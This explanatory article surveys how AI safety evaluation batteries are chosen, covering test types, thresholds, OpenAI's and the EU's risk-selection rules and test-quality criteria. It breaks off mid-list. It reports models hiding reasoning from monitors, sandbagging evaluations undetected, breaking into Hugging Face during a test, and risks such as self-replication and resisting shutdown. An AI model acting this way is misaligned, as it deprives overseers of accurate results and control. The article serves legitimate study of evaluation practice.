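# Choosing a standard battery of AI safety evaluations, and how the choice shapes decisions

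## What a safety test battery is, who assembles one and what it decides

Before an AI model reaches the public, its developer usually runs safety tests on it, and outsiders sometimes run more. Each test, called a safety evaluation, measures a capability, behaviour or safeguard of an AI system that bears on harm. A standard battery is a fixed set of these evaluations run on every model of a given class, so that people can compare the results and act on them. If the battery has no test for a danger, that danger will often go unnoticed until after release. Even a danger with a test may have no effect on the release if nobody has agreed beforehand to act on the score.

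OpenAI ran a battery of this kind on GPT-6 Astra for its release on 3 September 2026 and published the results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests at release. OpenAI gave the model difficult conversations from real use and counted how often its answers stayed within company policy. Separate sets covered users under 18, images, and tasks in which the model takes actions as well as writing. Automated attackers tried to argue the model out of its refusals or hid malicious instructions in material it would read. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to look for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions at odds with what the people in charge of the model intended. The simulation flagged roughly half as many of the more serious cases for GPT-6 Astra as for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

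The finding on hacking ability had the largest consequences. OpenAI concluded that Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This made Astra the first OpenAI model to reach the level the company calls Critical. OpenAI still released the model, but added protections. It encrypted the stored copies, extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use in which the model handles tools, and, as it had announced before the launch, limited advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first.

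### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation measures the best performance testers can get from a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classifies pre-release tests in its *Issue Brief* and places capability evaluations before the developer adds safeguards. Testers may use every available aid, including extra training, careful prompting, and scaffolding (software that lets the model use tools and work in steps). The Forum says they should have a particular kind of misuser in mind, such as someone who has stolen a model but lacks the computing power to retrain it, rather than an adversary with unlimited resources.

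A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when nobody pushes it. One test in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a model called GPT-6.1 Terra difficult hacking exercises with a honeypot, or planted bait, within reach. The model does well if it leaves the bait alone. This depends little on skill, so a very capable model may do well or badly.

A safeguard evaluation measures how well refusals, filters and other protections hold. The difference from a capability evaluation is clearest when a developer runs the same tasks on two versions of one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, describes tests on running a covert influence campaign. A "helpful-only" version, without safeguards, fell well short of being able to run one by itself. The finished version refused the tasks. If Anthropic had tested only the finished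 version, nobody could have told whether the model lacked the ability or was only refusing. This matters because an attacker may find a way around the refusal.

Safeguard scores also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted malicious instructions in third-party content on 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%. If an attacker made 100 independent attempts, each with the same chance of success, a model at the newer rate would withstand all of them about 81% of the time, compared with about 2% at the older rate. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it explains why OpenAI's multi-turn test of attacks on refusals is scored more strictly. When *n* attempts are allowed, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*.

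### The formats

The cheapest format is the automated question set, or benchmark. Testers put the same questions to every model, and a program usually marks the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-science model, lists several benchmarks, including one on troubleshooting virology experiments. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and their results are easy to compare. But CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a correct answer does not show whether the same information could be found with a web search, or whether it would change what a malicious person could do.

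Agent tasks resemble the harmful activity more closely than question sets do. The model receives tools and a goal and must carry out a series of steps, for instance in a simulated computer network. These tasks can measure separately abilities that a question set would combine. On Anthropic's cyber tests, Claude Opus 5 had become better at finding software vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, at exploiting them. This difference contributed to Anthropic's decision to set safeguards that let the model look for flaws in source code, which helps defenders, but still block it from searching compiled programs, a method attackers use more.

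In expert red teaming, specialists act as attackers and look for failures that no written test question covers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends it for exploring new risks, which testers can then measure more systematically. The results are hard to compare because, as CSET notes, they vary with the testers' expertise and even with their mood on the day.

The remaining format is the uplift study, which measures whether people do better with the model's help. Researchers give the same task to a group with the model and a control group without it (perhaps with web search only). If the shares that succeed are *p*₁ with the model and *p*₀ without it, the uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. This is the most direct measurement of the four formats, but differences between participants can obscure the model's effect. CSET cites a RAND Corporation study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest on planning biological attacks,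 in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model. Uplift studies also take a lot of effort, and Anthropic states that it may omit them for models that do not advance the frontier, since the result would probably not change its risk assessment. Omitting them is reasonable as long as Anthropic correctly judges whether a model advances the frontier.

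### From a score to a decision

A score of 70% on a virology test can guide a decision only when combined with a threat model and a capability threshold. A threat model describes how a model's capability or behaviour could lead to a specific harm, including who does what, how the model helps and what happens as a result. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop.

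Anthropic's policy on chemical and biological weapons sets two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and deploy them. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident about whether a model has reached CB-1. As a precaution, it treated Opus 5 as having done so and applied the corresponding protections. It judged that Opus 5 had not reached CB-2, although the model was comparable to Mythos 5 on the automated tests and in places slightly ahead. Additional evidence persuaded Anthropic that Mythos 5 was still the stronger of the two in this field. Even with explicit thresholds, deciding whether a model has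 reached one takes a good deal of judgement beyond the test scores.

Thresholds can cover other dangers too. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's determination that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra meets its Critical threshold for hacking and its lower "High" thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement. Astra is the first model rated High for AI self-improvement that OpenAI has deployed externally.

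A bad result on a blocking evaluation can stop a release, while the result of a tracking evaluation is recorded but cannot stop anything by itself. When OpenAI saw that Astra might reach the Critical level, it introduced blocking alignment evaluations that came before the model's wider use as a coding agent inside the company. Giving a model to the developer's own staff is also a release, and it is not obviously safer than an external one if the model can hack. Other findings on Astra were in effect tracking results. OpenAI found the model less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. Astra could also underperform on evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. OpenAI published these findings, said it was still investigating, and went ahead. A developer can turn a tracking evaluation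 like this into a blocking one by deciding that a further decline will hold back the next model.

In practice, a company that gets a worrying test result often adds safeguards and still releases the model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies did this in 2025, after tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Companies also do not promise to decide on test results alone. OpenAI calls its published evaluations "one part" of its decisions on safety and deployment, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*.

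### Who does the choosing

Developers choose most of the tests. Anthropic ran the majority of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house, and Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* finds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also do much of their testing in-house. Government institutes play a smaller part. The UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 5 for hacking ability and alignment. In the United States, the president ordered a voluntary scheme in June for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

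Independent evaluators depend on the developer for access, so they have to leave out tests that take longer than the access lasts, even ones that fit the danger well. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the case of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities. OpenAI agreed to five business days for Astra, but SecureBio got four, so it reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

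| Who assembles the battery | Decision it serves | Example or current state |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Whether to release a model, and with which safeguards | The tests that OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Astra |
| Government institutes | What to advise the government and the developer | The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic reported |
| Regulators | Whether a developer complies with the law | California and EU rules, for which Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework |
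| Industry consortia | How models compare, and which one a customer should buy | Benchmarks with common criteria; the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a shared vocabulary |
| Independent evaluators | Whether a developer's claims stand up to an audit, and what the public should know | SecureBio's assessment of Astra, which NPR describes |

A battery that suits one of these decisions may serve another badly. A customer comparing ten models needs identical tests under identical conditions. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know the worst it can do, so testers should adapt their methods to that model, which means the results can't be fairly compared with those of other models. Anyone who borrows a battery should therefore first find out which decision it was designed to inform.

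### Why fix the set in advance, and what it costs

Developers usually reuse a battery so that they can compare results between models. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.8 for chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment in May 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), and covered the same areas for Opus 5 two months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two related models, repeats most of the headings under which the company had tested Astra. But a test's contents can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets evolve, so readers should generally not compare scores across system cards. Readers can safely compare models in the same table, where OpenAI also gives current results for the older ones.

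A more practical benefit of a standard battery is predictability. A team that knows months ahead which tests are in the battery can plan staff and computing time for them, and outsiders know which results to expect and can ask about any that are missing.

A fixed set also protects against choosing the tests after seeing the results. If a model has an independent 20% chance of passing each of five reasonable tests for the same danger, a developer that names its test beforehand has a 20% chance of reporting a pass. A developer that runs all five and publishes only the best result has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵). This can happen without bad faith, because there is nearly always some reason to think that a test the model failed was faulty.

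A fixed set of tests keeps missing the same problems. OpenAI had no deployment test for excessive flattery when it released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the section on release decisions discusses. An entire test format can also miss problems. Kumari reports on a November 2026 Anthropic paper that argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

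Developers can also train to the test, deliberately or not, which raises the score but may not improve the ability or safety it is meant to measure. CSET compares this to teaching for an exam. To reduce the problem for Astra, OpenAI used a held-out attacker, an attacking model that had supplied no training data, to generate half the prompts in its fixed tests of attacks on refusals. But a model that recognises a familiar battery may still behave well only during the test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. Tests can also become saturated, which means that models score so near the maximum that the tests no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI dropped two older sets on malicious instructions for this reason. A battery therefore needs a procedure for replacing tests, although each replacement loses a little of the comparability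 that a fixed set is meant to provide.

### The position in December 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of its wording. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor, along with models that hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, but it includes no tests or thresholds.

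The companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December to set dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed on a deadline of 31 December 2026 for forming the internal team, hiring the external auditor and announcing a process for putting the internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committees meet by then.

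It is not yet settled what the auditors will test. Under the Accord they assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, while the White House's December statement has them "monitor model safety", which is a wider job. An auditor could do the narrower job by checking that the company ran its own battery properly, without assessing whether it contains the right tests. A legal analysis on Mondaq notes that the Accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications or independence, on testing methods, or on publishing the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that it does not set up a common auditor either. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to establish standards, although Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns. State and EU disclosure duties apply separately, but the Accord itself leaves the choice of tests for now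 to each company and the auditor it hires.

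## Choosing which risks to test for

A team assembling a battery has to list the harms it cares about before it can pick tests. If voter manipulation is not on the list, nobody will commission a test or set a threshold for it. OpenAI, the EU and the UK AI Security Institute have each published a rule for drawing up this list. OpenAI uses its rule to decide which dangers can hold back its own models. The EU's code of practice sets out which dangers developers should assess if they want to show that they comply with the law. The UK institute uses its rule to decide what its limited number of specialists should work on.

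### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most explicit rule. It covers AI capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm, which version 2 (15 April 2025) defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the bar this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that it deals with many lesser harms elsewhere. A battery for a customer-service chatbot would need a much lower bar, and the hazard list of the AILuminate benchmark, which a later section covers, is a closer fit.

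OpenAI assesses a capability using its own research and, where it thinks this appropriate, the views of academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government. It then tracks the capability if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path by which frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, would enable a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt capability evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
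3. Severe: a plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale defined above.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools and without frontier AI, at least not on that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of the baseline.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

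OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for these criteria. The 2021 baseline helps OpenAI detect risk that builds up gradually. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with those on the market at the time, small increases in risk could add up to a large danger without any single model looking much worse than the last.

This process produced three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). For each category, OpenAI maintains a threat model, sets the High and Critical thresholds mentioned in the previous section, and measures every model release that the framework covers. Within the first category, OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more damage than chemical ones, and it uses the biological results as indicators for the whole category. The label "biological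 and chemical" therefore doesn't mean that the battery tests chemical weapons as thoroughly as biological ones.

OpenAI has a separate list of research categories for capabilities that do not meet all five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. Version 2 has five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction
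- sandbagging, or performing differently on a safety test than under real conditions
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown
- undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving the people or systems that oversee the model
- nuclear and radiological capabilities

OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better measurements in these areas, and to publish summaries where feasible, but it does not promise a test at every release. A research category can still affect a decision indirectly. For example, if OpenAI finds that a model can undermine safeguards, and the model is also rated High in a tracked category, the company has to show that its protections would work despite that ability.

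The new version moved several dangers between the lists. OpenAI split "model autonomy", previously one tracked category, into self-improvement, which it still tracks, and long-range autonomy and replication, which became research categories because their threat models were not mature enough. Fortune (2025) reported that the changes divided safety experts. Some praised the clearer categories and the stronger emphasis on threats such as autonomous replication, while others, including Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, voiced concerns. The praise is only partly deserved for replication, which now has its own heading but a weaker status. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch judged the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and much better on the risks of misaligned models inside the company, but too vague about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards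 work.

Everyone who approves these choices works for OpenAI or sits on its board. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments, reviews and approves the threat models for the tracked categories. It also reviews proposed changes to the framework, including changes to the list of categories, but it can only recommend them. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision, appoints the group's members and can act without the group's participation. A board committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision. Outsiders can advise, but the framework does not give them a vote on the list.

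### The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, for two reasons. GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and in July OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The company promised that the revised framework would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and said it intended to involve external organisations. It did not announce new criteria for choosing risks.

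The break-in also bears on the "plausible" criterion. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Judging whether a harm is plausible requires the same kind of estimate, so a team that expects too little of its next model will leave out harms that the model can cause.

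OpenAI's five criteria appear to remain in force. The company had not announced a replacement framework by 1 December 2026. It applied the existing one when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, and its ratings of the later GPT-6.2 Astra still used the three tracked categories of April 2025. But OpenAI's practice has moved beyond the criteria, which only select capabilities. Later in September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said OpenAI was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risk of continuing to train a model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release. These reviews also require evidence of how a model tends to behave.

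It is less clear who is responsible for the list. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, traces the report to the Financial Times and adds that OpenAI disputes it, saying the team still exists.

### The EU's fixed list and open search

In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted a rule that combines a fixed list of risks with an open search. They chaired the expert groups behind the Code's safety and security chapter. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, and this chapter concerns providers of the most advanced models on the EU market. It covers "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale risks from such models.

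CSET notes that developers who sign the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. These risks don't first have to meet a set of criteria like OpenAI's five. A signatory may conclude that its model's risk in one of the four areas is acceptable, but it must still assess that area.

The signatory then looks for other risks, starting from broad types of harm, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) summarises as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society. From these it lists the risks its own model could pose, using outside research, experience with similar models, reports of incidents and near misses, and information from the EU's AI Office. It analyses the nature and sources of each listed risk and decides which are systemic.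 For each systemic risk, including the four specified ones, it writes scenarios of how the harm could occur.

Suppose a company's records after release show some users becoming isolated as they rely more on its chatbot. The company could consider this as a possible risk to public health. It would have to examine how many people the problem affects, how serious the effects are and which features of the model contribute to them, and then decide whether the risk is systemic. If it decides the risk is systemic, the Code requires further analysis, including model evaluations.

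Samwald and colleagues also provide for dangers that nobody can yet assess well. The Code's recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks on which scientific data are missing or poor, and say developers should consider how fast models are spreading and improving. Under OpenAI's rule, poor data would be a reason not to track such a risk. Signatories must also reassess their whole framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for instance, a serious incident suggests that one of their models poses unacceptable risks.

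The search for risks depends on the developer's willingness to find them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as the company's public summary for the EU Code and also covers a Californian law, describes a risk assessment that draws on internal research and outside advice. The resulting list contains only the four risks that the Code already specifies. OpenAI may have considered others and rejected them for good reasons, but readers cannot tell from the framework which ones.

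### The UK institute's rule

The UK AI Security Institute works on risks that are significant and plausible, and for which it has the expertise. It sets no numerical threshold for "significant", such as the thousands of casualties that OpenAI uses. This lets the institute take up new dangers quickly, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether it applies its criteria consistently.

A public body that advises others and does not decide on releases can sensibly limit its tests to risks it has the expertise to assess. If it tested how much a model helps with pathogens but had no virologists, nobody could interpret the results. But a risk may be missing from the institute's list because of who works there, however dangerous that risk is. A developer that copied the list would omit the same risks without having the institute's reason for omitting them. Small teams will often have to limit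 their tests in the same way, and they can avoid misleading others by naming the risks they left out for lack of expertise separately from those they considered minor.

### Persuasion under the different rules

The treatment of persuasion has varied more under these rules than that of any other risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, made it a tracked category. According to Fortune, OpenAI also said at the time that it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk, so on paper a bad persuasion result could have stopped a release. Version 2 of the framework removed persuasion and did not keep it even as a research category.

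OpenAI's main reason was that the risks of persuasion do not fit the framework's criteria, particularly its definition of severe harm. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its support for industry standards and state laws on labelling the origin of AI content. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the company's other measures for handling the risk: the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave; restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations into misuse, including influence operations.

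The newsletter writer thezvi rejected this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but argued that OpenAI still had a responsibility too. He considered it a strength of the 2023 version that it included persuasion, since other companies' frameworks didn't. He also cited that version's Critical threshold, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, a far more dangerous ability than writing effective campaign leaflets.

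His strongest argument concerns the threshold. OpenAI judges biological capabilities partly by their most extreme outcome, which it thinks could be millions of deaths. If it judged persuasion the same way, a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would plausibly meet the definition of severe harm, for instance by persuading staff at a power company to disable their safeguards. OpenAI may believe that no model will come close to this ability, but it did not argue that the risk was implausible. Its point about society is also weaker as a reason to stop testing, because the people who have to prepare a response would benefit from knowing how persuasive the models are.

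Other organisations moved in the opposite direction. The EU Code, published three months after OpenAI's change, made harmful manipulation one of its four specified risks. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a harmful manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework, covering models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the likely result. By the autumn, the gap in other companies' frameworks that thezvi had complained about in May had begun to close.

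OpenAI brought manipulation back into its own documents on 28 May 2026, when it published the Frontier Governance Framework. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the new document supplements the old one. The new framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. That financial threshold is less than a hundredth of the Preparedness Framework's. The harmful manipulation it covers includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

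But while OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing capability for hacking, weapons and loss of control, it lists none under the "Risk tiers" heading for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing the model beforehand. This is a reasonable argument for influence operations, where each message may look harmless and only the pattern across many accounts reveals the campaign. However, monitoring finds a campaign only once it has begun, and OpenAI cannot monitor a stolen copy of a model running on someone else's computers. The EU Code also lists model evaluations among the elements of analysis for every identified risk, with no exception for manipulation.

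Testing before release is also possible, at least in part, as in Anthropic's influence-campaign tests of Claude Opus 5 (see the previous section). Researchers at the UK institute have run large experiments on how far chatbots can shift people's political opinions.

The Model Spec sets out what OpenAI wants its models to do but does not measure what they can do, so it cannot fill this gap. OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The company acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

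### The five criteria applied to three harms

The table applies OpenAI's rule to persuasion, emotional reliance (depending on a chatbot for emotional support to a harmful degree) and help with biological weapons. OpenAI has not published a verdict on each criterion. It tracks biological capabilities, so it must hold that they meet all five criteria, and it has stated its conclusion on persuasion. The remaining verdicts are the author's and open to dispute.

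| Criterion | Help with biological weapons | Persuasion | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes (OpenAI) | Yes (author) | Yes for individuals, uncertain for thousands (author) |
| Measurable | Yes (OpenAI) | Partly (author) | Partly (author) |
| Severe | Yes (OpenAI) | No (OpenAI); possibly at the extreme (author) | Depends on how one adds up the harm (author) |
| Net new | Yes (OpenAI) | Partly (author) | Probably (author) |
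| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes (OpenAI) | Sometimes (author) | Mostly no (author) |
| Outcome | Tracked (OpenAI) | On neither list (OpenAI) | On neither list (OpenAI); would not qualify for tracking (author) |

Biological weapons closely fit OpenAI's criteria. The causal path has recognisable stages, which OpenAI calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, and specialists can write test questions for each. OpenAI's High threshold includes the comparison with 2021, since a model meets it by giving a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available then. An epidemic may take months to spread, so the harm is not instantaneous, but the deaths are irreversible.

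Persuasion fits the criteria less clearly. Governments and campaigners ran influence operations long before 2021, but they had to pay people to write the messages. Persuasion could therefore still count as "net new", which covers outcomes that become possible at a much lower cost. Voters who believe a false story can later change their minds, but the election result usually stands. Severity is the hardest criterion to apply because OpenAI defines it by deaths, grave injuries and money, and a manipulated election could do great damage to a democracy without causing many deaths or grave injuries or a large financial loss.

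Whether emotional reliance meets a framework's threshold for harm depends largely on whether separate cases are added together. If a chatbot has 500 million users and relying on it gravely harms one in 100,000 of them, 5,000 people are harmed, which is enough for "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework counts deaths or losses from a single incident, so 5,000 separate cases would not meet its threshold even if all were fatal. Reliance also develops slowly, and a developer can often change the model or direct the user to help before the harm becomes permanent. OpenAI does study how its models affect emotional well-being, though outside the Preparedness Framework, and in October 2025 it added tests for emotional reliance to its standard set (discussed in the section on release decisions).

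The criteria do not carry equal weight. A capability that fails on measurability can still become a research category, because OpenAI includes in that list anything that could cause or contribute to severe harm. A capability that fails on severity is left off both lists. If OpenAI had judged only severity differently, it could have kept persuasion as a research category.

Requiring all five criteria also biases the rule towards excluding risks. If a risk meets all five, and assessors have an independent 90% chance of recognising that it meets each one, they would track the risk only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). In practice their errors would not be independent, but a team using such a rule should still expect to miss some risks that belong on its list, and should re-examine any that failed only one criterion.

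### Measurability as a condition

Of the five criteria, "measurable" is the hardest to judge. It is meant to exclude tests that bear little relation to the danger. Such tests use up staff and computing time, and they can do harm because a model that passes them looks safe. If a developer promised to test for "damage to society" and then gave the model a multiple-choice quiz on civics, the score would not show whether the model could cause that damage. OpenAI guards against this by requiring evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm.

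But the criterion also makes the list depend on which tests people have already built. Researchers can write a virology quiz in a few months, while an experiment on how months of conversation with a chatbot change someone's beliefs has to run for at least those months and needs many participants. A team that lists only what it can measure will fill its battery with quick tests and may then assume the battery represents the dangers. A company also has less reason to pay for tests of a harm that is not on its list, so the harm may stay off the list.

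This can happen even to one of the most severe dangers, nuclear weapons. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its research categories partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Secrecy laws limit what can be measured, but they don't affect how much a model could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI also had other reasons, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. It still tests whether its models refuse dangerous requests about weapons, and it plans to consult the US government on how to assess the risk.

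OpenAI's research categories are a substantial answer to this problem because they oblige the company to work on tests that do not exist yet. Their weakness is that OpenAI sets no deadline for finishing a test or moving a category to the tracked list. Sandbagging, for example, could undermine the results in all three tracked categories, because a model that deliberately does badly on a hacking test will look safer than it is. While sandbagging remains a research category, OpenAI suggests finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

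Under the EU's approach, a risk's place on the list doesn't depend on which tests are available, but this can lead to entries like OpenAI's on harmful manipulation, which has a heading but no levels. An empty entry is still more useful than leaving manipulation out, because a regulator or journalist who sees it can ask when OpenAI will fill it in.

Someone drawing up a new list can get most of the benefit of both approaches by deciding separately whether each harm matters and whether an adequate test for it exists. Harms that meet both conditions go into the battery. Those that matter but lack an adequate test stay on the list, marked as untested, with a named person responsible for finding or commissioning a test and a date for reviewing progress. Until there is a test, the developer can rely on other measures, such as limiting access or monitoring use, as long as it does not report the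 missing test as a pass.

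## Choosing the tests for each risk

For each harm on the list, the team has to find out whether an adequate test exists. Often several tests are meant to cover the same harm, and their names don't reliably show what they measure. Two tests of "refusal" may rank the same models differently, and a test of "bias" may mostly measure how well a model reads. The table gives eight criteria for judging an individual test.

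| Criterion | Definition | How to check it | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | The score reflects the danger in question | Read a sample of questions with a specialist and compare them with the threat model | Scores improve, but the harm in real use does not become rarer |
| Room below the ceiling | The best models still score well short of the maximum | Run the strongest current models | They all score close to 100% |
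| Precision | Chance variation is smaller than the differences that matter | Calculate the margin of error | A second run reverses the ranking |
| Sound scoring | The marking gives the right verdict on each answer | Have specialists re-mark a random sample without seeing the first marks | A harmful answer passes because it includes a warning |
| No leaked answers | The model has not met the questions or answers before | Write new questions of equal difficulty and compare the scores | The model does much better on the old questions |
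| No effect of recognition | The model behaves the same whether or not it notices the test | Run the same task in an obvious and a realistic setting | The model behaves better in the obvious one |
| Cost and time | The team can finish before the release decision | Time a full trial run on an older model | The team cuts the test short, or gets the results too late |
| Danger of the test | Running the test cannot harm anyone | Have specialists attack the test environment first | The model reaches a system outside it |

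Validity should come first, because more questions or better marking cannot rescue a test that measures the wrong thing.

### Checking what an existing test measures

Few teams have time to write every test themselves. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, covers how to use existing tests. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI bodies from nine countries and the EU. The Network advises evaluators to define their purpose and what they want to measure before they survey public benchmarks. For each candidate, they should write down exactly what its makers claim it measures, then judge that claim by how the makers built and validated the test and how others have used it. They should also read some of the questions where possible.

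The Network then asks how the test relates to the danger. If the test measures the dangerous ability directly, evaluators should check that its tasks cover enough of that ability and resemble real use. If the test is less directly related, they need threat models, examples of use and specialist knowledge to justify the connection. For instance, a multiple-choice virology test is only loosely connected to the danger that a novice will make a pathogen, because the novice also lacks laboratory skills and materials. Evaluators should also consider whether the difficulty suits the models, whether there is a reliable human score for comparison, how varied and numerous the questions are, and whether models may have trained on them.

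This guidance covers only the part of a safety battery that a program marks automatically, which is mostly capability evaluations. It leaves out safeguard tests, agent tasks, propensity evaluations and uplift studies. The Network also warns that deciding to automate marking can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can mark easily. The list of risks can be skewed in the same way, as the previous section described, so a team may favour machine-marked tests at both stages.

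A team cannot tell just by reading a test's questions whether the results will hold outside the test. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that this is very difficult to establish, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) shows how results from a test and from real use can differ. OpenAI tested for emotional reliance with deliberately difficult conversations and also measured it in a small share of real use. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on the difficult conversations (0.785 against 0.812, where 1 is best) but better in real use, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that improvement. Both results may be right, because the difficult set is close to a worst case and most real conversations are not. A team that wants to know how badly a model can behave needs the difficult set, while measurements from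 real use better show how often users meet the problem.

### Separating safety from general ability

A more capable model may score higher on a safety test simply because it understands the questions better. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a way to detect this. They use the word "safetywashing" for presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

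1. Collect many models' scores on a range of general benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common-sense reasoning.
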